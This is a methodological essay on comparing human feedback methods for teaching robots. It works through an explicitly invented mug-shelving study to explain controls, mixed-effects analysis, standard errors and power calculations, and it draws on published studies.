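The MineRL BASALT competitions, which used the video game Minecraft, let entrants choose their methods and had people judge the resulting agents. Human judges can notice things a built-in score would miss, and each team has a strong incentive to make its own method work well. But the results compare complete systems, and a skilled team may win with a method that would do badly if another team used it. Limits on computing and human feedback during training can't remove that advantage, because they don't count the months a team may have spent developing its software beforehand.

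### What each study held equal

All eight studies in the table held some measure of feedback, time or opportunity equal, but the measure varied from study to study. The last column lists the differences most likely to affect each result.

| Study | Feedback compared | Held equal | Left unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palan and colleagues | Demonstrations; demonstrations plus preferences | Expected learning by a simulated agent; balanced order | Difficulty of the controls; waiting |
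| Mehta and Losey | Demonstrations; mixtures with corrections and preferences | Six pieces of feedback; varied order | Algorithm; training time |
| Laskey and colleagues | Whole demonstrations; commands for the robot's own states | 60 trajectories | Controls; difficulty of the states |
| Suay | Rewards and guidance; moving the arms; choosing actions | Ten minutes per algorithm; rotated order | Interface; how each algorithm generalised |
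| Yu and colleagues | Good or bad; scores from 0 to 10 | Clips; pay; nearly equal time | A filter for scores only |
| White and colleagues | Ratings; preferences | 30 minutes per method; random order | Number of answers; clips per answer |
| Hindemith and colleagues | Stars; preferences | Starting demonstration; maximum attempts | Algorithm (checked with cameras); number of answers |
| *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* | Judgements; recommended actions | Introduction; initial response time | Effect of late key presses; length of session |

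## How would a fair comparison be designed and analysed?

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether demonstrations or preferences are the better way to teach a robot arm to stand a mug upright on a shelf. The study in this section and its numbers are invented, except for numbers from a named source. The teachers are people, but the arm is simulated, so agents can practise easily and all face the same tests. Every teacher spends 60 minutes on each method.

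### From the question to the first session

The laboratory's researchers ask which method gives a beginner, meaning an adult who has never taught a robot, the better agent after an hour of teaching. They decide in advance that a difference of at least 10 percentage points in the agent's success rate would matter, because with a smaller gap most people might as well choose the method they find more pleasant.

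The study compares only two methods because a third could require many more participants. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (Brysbaert, 2019) gives the sample sizes needed to detect a medium-sized effect when everyone tries every condition. Two conditions need 34 people. Adding a third that does as well as one of the others raises this to 50, and adding one that falls halfway between them raises it to 195, because the study then has to detect smaller differences.

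**Effort.** The 60 minutes include every part of the earlier formula for human effort, from instructions and practice to waiting. The number of demonstrations or answers can vary. Software records when each one is given, so the researchers can also train agents on only the first 30 or 45 minutes of feedback and see whether a different method leads. Participants use each method on a separate day, because an hour is long enough to tire them. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report that people tend to give less feedback, and less positive feedback, as time goes on.

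**Pilot.** Six teachers who take no part in the main study try both methods first. Clips of their agents attempting the mug task form a shared pool for the preference questions. The researchers can then reuse one person's answers for several runs, but the result applies only to preferences about a fixed set of clips, not to questions about each agent's current behaviour.

**Practice.** Teachers practise until they reach a set skill level, for up to 20 minutes of their hour. For demonstrations, the measure is how similar the path and timing are across a teacher's last five successful attempts. For preferences, it is how often the teacher gives the same answer when a pair of clips comes up twice. The researchers set each standard at the level beyond which ten more minutes of practice improved the pilot teachers' agents by less than 3 points. Anyone who hasn't met the standard after 20 minutes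 still goes on to teach and stays in the data.

A fixed practice time is simpler. In *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* (2025), people had 15 minutes to get used to a robot arm and practise a simple task with both teaching methods. Both methods involved guiding the arm by hand, so they required similar skills.

**Interface.** Half the teachers demonstrate with a virtual-reality controller and half with a spacemouse, while everyone gives preferences with a screen and two keys. If demonstrations beat preferences with one device but lose to them with the other, the laboratory will know not to claim a general result. This check can catch only large differences between the devices. Reliably detecting a difference where demonstrations lead by half a standard deviation with one device and not at all with the other would take about 130 people, according to Brysbaert's tables.

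**Tuning.** The pilot teachers also teach a second task, putting a bowl in a rack. For each algorithm, the researchers try 30 random settings on that feedback, choose the one that succeeds most with the bowl, and fix it before the main study so that scores from the mug task can't influence the choice. They also report the expected best score for smaller numbers of settings, to show how each method does with less tuning.

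**Order.** The researchers shuffle 44 cards to divide the teachers into four groups of 11, one for each combination of device and order. Equal group sizes remove any order bias that affects both methods equally. In case practice helps one method more than the other, the researchers also compare the methods using only each person's first session.

### What to measure and what to keep

The main outcome is the percentage of 200 test attempts in which the agent stands the mug on the shelf. Every agent faces the same 200 starting positions. The researchers specify this outcome in advance because a study with several outcomes usually produces at least one significant result. Brysbaert describes Maxwell's simulation of a study with three real, medium-sized effects and only ten people per group. At least one effect was significant in 71 per cent of the simulated studies, but all three were significant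 in only 4 per cent. Workload, failed attempts during teaching and people's opinions are therefore secondary outcomes.

Patterson and colleagues recommend adding reference agents to put the scores in context. Two would be enough here, one that moves at random and one trained on the simulator's own reward. If the reward-trained agent succeeds in 95 per cent of attempts, and agents taught by the two methods succeed in 12 and 8 per cent, then neither method taught the task.

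Software can count upright mugs, but people must judge whether the way the arm moves is acceptable, and they shouldn't know which method taught which agent. *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026) describes such a test. Ten people compared clips of robot movements derived either from teleoperation or from videos of human hands, without knowing which was which. At least six people judged each clip, and nobody saw the same clip twice. All the clips showed successful attempts, so the judges could not take failures into account, a problem the laboratory would avoid by choosing clips at random from all attempts.

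The laboratory publishes the raw demonstrations, the answers with their clips, the score of every run and tuning trial, and a timed log of what each teacher did. Suppose the log shows that an average preference session had 40 minutes of answering and 12 of waiting, while an average demonstration session had 30 minutes of recording and 10 of putting the mug back. A company whose software resets the task automatically could leave out the 10 minutes of resetting and retrain the agents on equal amounts of the remaining time. Someone who plans to teach twenty tasks could spread the practice time over all of them.

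Researchers can also use good records to answer questions they didn't originally have in mind. *How Should We Teach Robots?* compared devices using demonstrations recorded for a study of how tasks branch. About 4 per cent were unsafe to replay, and the researchers counted them as failures. The plan should include a rule like this, because dropping unsafe recordings would favour the device that produced most of them.

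### Why the teacher is the unit of evidence

The laboratory trains five agents on each teacher's demonstrations and five on the same teacher's preferences, for a total of 440 runs. Runs that share a teacher are not independent evidence about the methods. If one teacher always grips the mug at an awkward angle, all five agents trained on those demonstrations will have the same problem. Training more agents with the same teacher would measure the effect of that teacher's habits more precisely, but would provide no information about other teachers.

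Suppose the true difference between the methods varies from teacher to teacher with a standard deviation of 20 points, and runs with the same feedback vary with a standard deviation of 15. With N teachers and R runs per method, the standard error, or typical error in the estimated average difference, is

standard error = √[(20² + 2 × 15² / R) / N].

The 2 is there because both methods have runs that vary. Extra runs shrink only the second term, while extra teachers shrink both.

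| Teachers | Runs per teacher and method | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 32 | 7.3 |
| 16 | 5 | 160 | 5.5 |
| 16 | 50 | 1,600 | 5.1 |
| 32 | 1 | 64 | 5.2 |
| 32 | 5 | 320 | 3.9 |
| 44 | 5 | 440 | 3.3 |

With 16 teachers, increasing the runs from 5 to 50 takes ten times as much computing and barely improves the estimate. Even unlimited runs would leave a standard error of 5. Doubling the number of teachers helps far more, and 32 teachers with one run per method give almost as precise an estimate as 16 teachers with 50.

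A study with one teacher can look misleadingly precise. With 50 runs per method, the standard error is only 3 points for that teacher's data, but about 20 points when the result is used as an estimate for teachers in general.

The 20 points also include luck within a session, such as a teacher having a bad day. The design can't separate this from lasting differences between teachers, because each teacher has only one session per method. Recruiting more teachers averages out both.

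Patterson and colleagues warn that five runs are almost never enough for strong claims about an algorithm. Here each method has 220 runs, five for each of 44 teachers, so the warning applies to conclusions about a single teacher but not to the overall average. Sun and colleagues, who tested guided practice for demonstrators, trained just one agent per person and task, all with the same random seed, and tested each agent in ten attempts. Their evidence comes from the ten people in each group. Varying the seed between people would have required no extra training runs and made the results less dependent on one seed.

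### A model with terms for method, order, teacher and run

A mixed-effects model keeps these sources of variation apart. Some of its terms are the same for everyone (fixed effects), and others vary from teacher to teacher or run to run (random effects). For teacher i, the model is

score = μ + βM + δP + uᵢ + vᵢM + e.

Here μ is the overall average. M is ½ for demonstrations and −½ for preferences, so β is the average lead of demonstrations over preferences, which is what the laboratory wants to know. P is ½ for the second session and −½ for the first, so δ is the gain from going second. uᵢ is how much better or worse than average teacher i does across both methods, vᵢ is how far that teacher's lead differs from β, and e is the chance variation between runs. An extra term can let β differ between the two devices.

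Suppose μ = 60, β = 10 and δ = 4, and a teacher with u = 8 and v = −6 gives preferences first. The expected scores are

demonstrations: 60 + 5 + 2 + 8 − 3 = 72

preferences: 60 − 5 − 2 + 8 + 3 = 64.

Demonstrations lead by 8 points for this teacher, which is the average lead of 10, minus 6 for how this teacher differs from the average, plus 4 from practice.

The term vᵢ is easy to leave out, and omitting it distorts the results more than omitting any other term. A model that includes only uᵢ allows for some people being better teachers, but assumes that the difference between methods is the same for everyone. With 16 teachers and 5 runs per method, it would give a standard error of about 2.9 instead of 5.5. If the methods were equally good, the laboratory would then find a significant difference in about 30 per cent of studies instead of 5 per cent.

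When every teacher has the same number of runs, the researchers can avoid this mistake with a simpler calculation. They average each teacher's five runs per method, subtract one average from the other, and analyse the 44 differences. The full model is more useful when some runs fail or some people miss a session.

Whichever calculation they use, the researchers should report a range for the difference between the two methods. Patterson and colleagues point out that the methods' separate ranges can overlap even when the difference is clear, because paired scores share some of their variation. With 44 teachers, a 10-point lead would have a 95 per cent range of about 3 to 17 points.

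### A published example

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) used a mixed-effects model to compare three ways for a robot to request demonstrations. Twelve people guided a real robot arm by hand to teach it to carry a mug. The robot either simply asked for demonstrations, showed its current behaviour first, or named the part of the task it was unsure about, such as the distance to keep from a laptop. Everyone tried all three, with two people in each of the six possible orders.

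Learning a reward function from the demonstrations involves chance, so the researchers repeated it 100 times and kept the median. They also averaged each person's scores across the two tasks. The repetitions made each person's score more reliable without increasing the number of participants. Their statistical model included a random effect for each participant and a term for order.

When the robot named what it was unsure about, the learned reward functions improved by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards. They got worse by 0.018 and 0.016 in the other two conditions. The difference among the three conditions was highly significant, with F(2, 22) = 14.94. The 22 is (12 − 1) × (3 − 1), for 12 people and 3 conditions, which confirms that the unit of analysis was the person, not the repetition.

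One follow-up test reports t(23) = 4.56, so it treated 24 combinations of person and task as independent. In the worst case, where each person's two tasks give the same information, t would fall to about 3.2 with 11 degrees of freedom, and the result would still be significant.

The more serious problem, which no statistical model can solve, is that the learning algorithm treated the conditions differently. When the robot named a part of the task, the algorithm gave extra weight to that part in the new demonstrations. It didn't in the other conditions, because the researchers could not assume that people had concentrated on that part. When they used the same weighting in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The main result therefore supports the combination of explanation and weighting, but doesn't show that the explanations alone produced better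 demonstrations.

Workload did not differ significantly between conditions either, but twelve people are too few to show that it was the same. According to Brysbaert's figures, a study needs about 215 people to show that a difference is smaller than 0.2 standard deviations, even when everyone tries both conditions.

### How many teachers are enough?

The power of a study is its chance of finding a significant difference when a true difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level. For a medium effect (half a standard deviation), this takes about 34 people if each uses both methods. If each uses only one, it takes 64 per group, or 128 in total, according to *Have I Got the Power?* (Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues, 2022).

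These two numbers refer to different standard deviations. The 34 is based on how much the difference between methods varies from person to person, and the 64 on how much people's scores vary. If r is the correlation between people's scores with the two methods, the effect sizes are related by

effect on differences = effect on scores / √(2(1 − r)).

The effect size measured on scores equals the effect size measured on differences when r, the correlation between people's scores with the two methods, is 0.5. If people who are good at one method are usually good at the other (r = 0.8), an effect of 0.5 on scores becomes 0.79 on differences, and 15 people are enough. If r is only 0.2, it becomes 0.40 and the study needs 52 people. A low correlation is quite possible, because demonstrating takes skill with the controls and giving preferences takes judgement.

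In the mug study, the difference between a teacher's two average scores has a standard deviation of √490, or about 22 points. A lead of 10 points is therefore 0.45 standard deviations, and detecting it takes 41 teachers. The laboratory recruits 44 so that it can divide them evenly into four groups.

Recent studies of robot teaching often have between 8 and 16 participants. *How Should We Teach Robots?* had 8, *DexDirect* had 10 and Merker and colleagues had 12. With 8 participants, a study in which everyone uses both methods has about 23 per cent power to detect a medium effect, rising to about 46 per cent with 16. Studies in neighbouring fields are often small too. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a 2016 survey by Caine that found a median of 20 participants in user studies at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Bartlett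 and colleagues found that only 5 of 68 experimental papers at two robotics conferences reported a power analysis.

A small sample is a problem when the methods perform similarly. It is fine when the effect is huge, as in the study by Sun and colleagues, where agents taught by guided teachers did about 60 points better. With 16 teachers in the mug study, a lead usually has to reach about 12 points to be significant. If demonstrations truly lead by 5 points, a significant result in their favour will usually show at least twice that lead.

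The laboratory has to assume an effect size to plan the study, and a small pilot is too imprecise to provide one. If the true lead were 10 points, a pilot with six teachers could easily give an estimate anywhere from −8 to 28. Brysbaert considers pilots useful for testing procedures but nearly worthless for estimating effects, and warns that published effects tend to be too large. The laboratory can avoid both problems by planning the study around the smallest lead that would matter.

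Researchers can also simulate the study. They generate thousands of sets of made-up scores from the mixed-effects model, analyse each set and count how often the analysis detects the difference. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) calculated that it needed 27 participants using a standard formula and 28 using a simulation, and it recruited 32. But it took the effect size from earlier work and planned a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. Both choices can make the calculated number of participants too low.

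### Is this too expensive or too artificial?

Even with these controls, the study's budget is modest for a robotics project. The main study takes 88 hours of teachers' time, and the pilot takes another 24 if each pilot teacher spends an hour per method on each task. At $20 an hour, that comes to $2,240. A researcher also has to be present, which roughly doubles the hours. Several of the controls, such as shuffling the order and logging the time, cost almost nothing.

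The objection is stronger when suitable teachers are hard to find, as with nurses or people in their eighties. Bartlett and colleagues accept that a small study can still be worthwhile in such cases, if the researchers report its power and word the conclusion cautiously. They recommend calculating power from the effect the researchers expected before the study. Power calculated from the observed effect adds little information, because it depends directly on the p-value.

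Another objection is that people teaching at home don't use a timer, a practice standard or a fixed method. They stop when they are satisfied and change their approach when it isn't working. Fixing the amount of feedback can also hide a real advantage. Merker and colleagues suspect that clear requests from the robot would save people effort by reducing the number of demonstrations needed, but everyone in their study gave the same number.

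Researchers can drop any control that the research question doesn't require. In *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²*, participants divided the task into steps however they liked. After both sessions, the mug study could add up to half an hour in which people use either method or a mixture and stop when they want. This would show how people naturally teach, but it can't replace the controlled sessions, because people would choose their own method. If those who are good with the interface choose to demonstrate, the demonstration agents will look better partly because of who taught them.

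### What to keep when money is short

If the laboratory has the resources for only half of this, it should reduce the number of runs before the number of teachers. With 44 teachers, going from five runs per method to one raises the standard error from 3.3 to 4.4, whereas halving the number of teachers raises it to 4.7. It is also worth still having each person use both methods, unless practice with one is likely to change how people use the other. Random order, a time log, equal tuning and fresh seeds should all stay, because they require few resources and leaving them out can reverse a result.

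The laboratory can drop the judges, the free half-hour and the extra time budgets. It can also drop the second device if it limits its conclusion to the first. It could replace the practice standard with a fixed ten minutes of practice and limit its conclusion to people who have had that much.

Patterson and colleagues suggest that researchers who can't make conditions equal should deliberately put their own method at a disadvantage. If the laboratory invented the preference method, it could give demonstrators the better device and tune the demonstration method more. A win for preferences would then be more convincing, although it wouldn't show how large the lead would have been under equal conditions. A loss would be hard to interpret, since the disadvantage might have caused it.

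### When simulated teachers are enough

Some questions can be answered without human teachers. To find out whether an algorithm still works when 20 per cent of its labels are wrong, a researcher can reverse 20 per cent of them. Simulated teachers are also useful for finding bugs and for comparing two algorithms on exactly the same feedback, provided the conclusions are limited to that kind of feedback.

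Simulated teachers can help decide which methods are worth testing with people. A method that fails even with thousands of perfect answers probably isn't. There are exceptions: in the study by Christiano and colleagues, the simulated Ant robot learned better from people than from a perfect labeller.

Simulated teachers can't answer the mug study's question, because the researchers would have to assume the time per demonstration, the practice time and the error rates, and those assumptions could determine which method wins.
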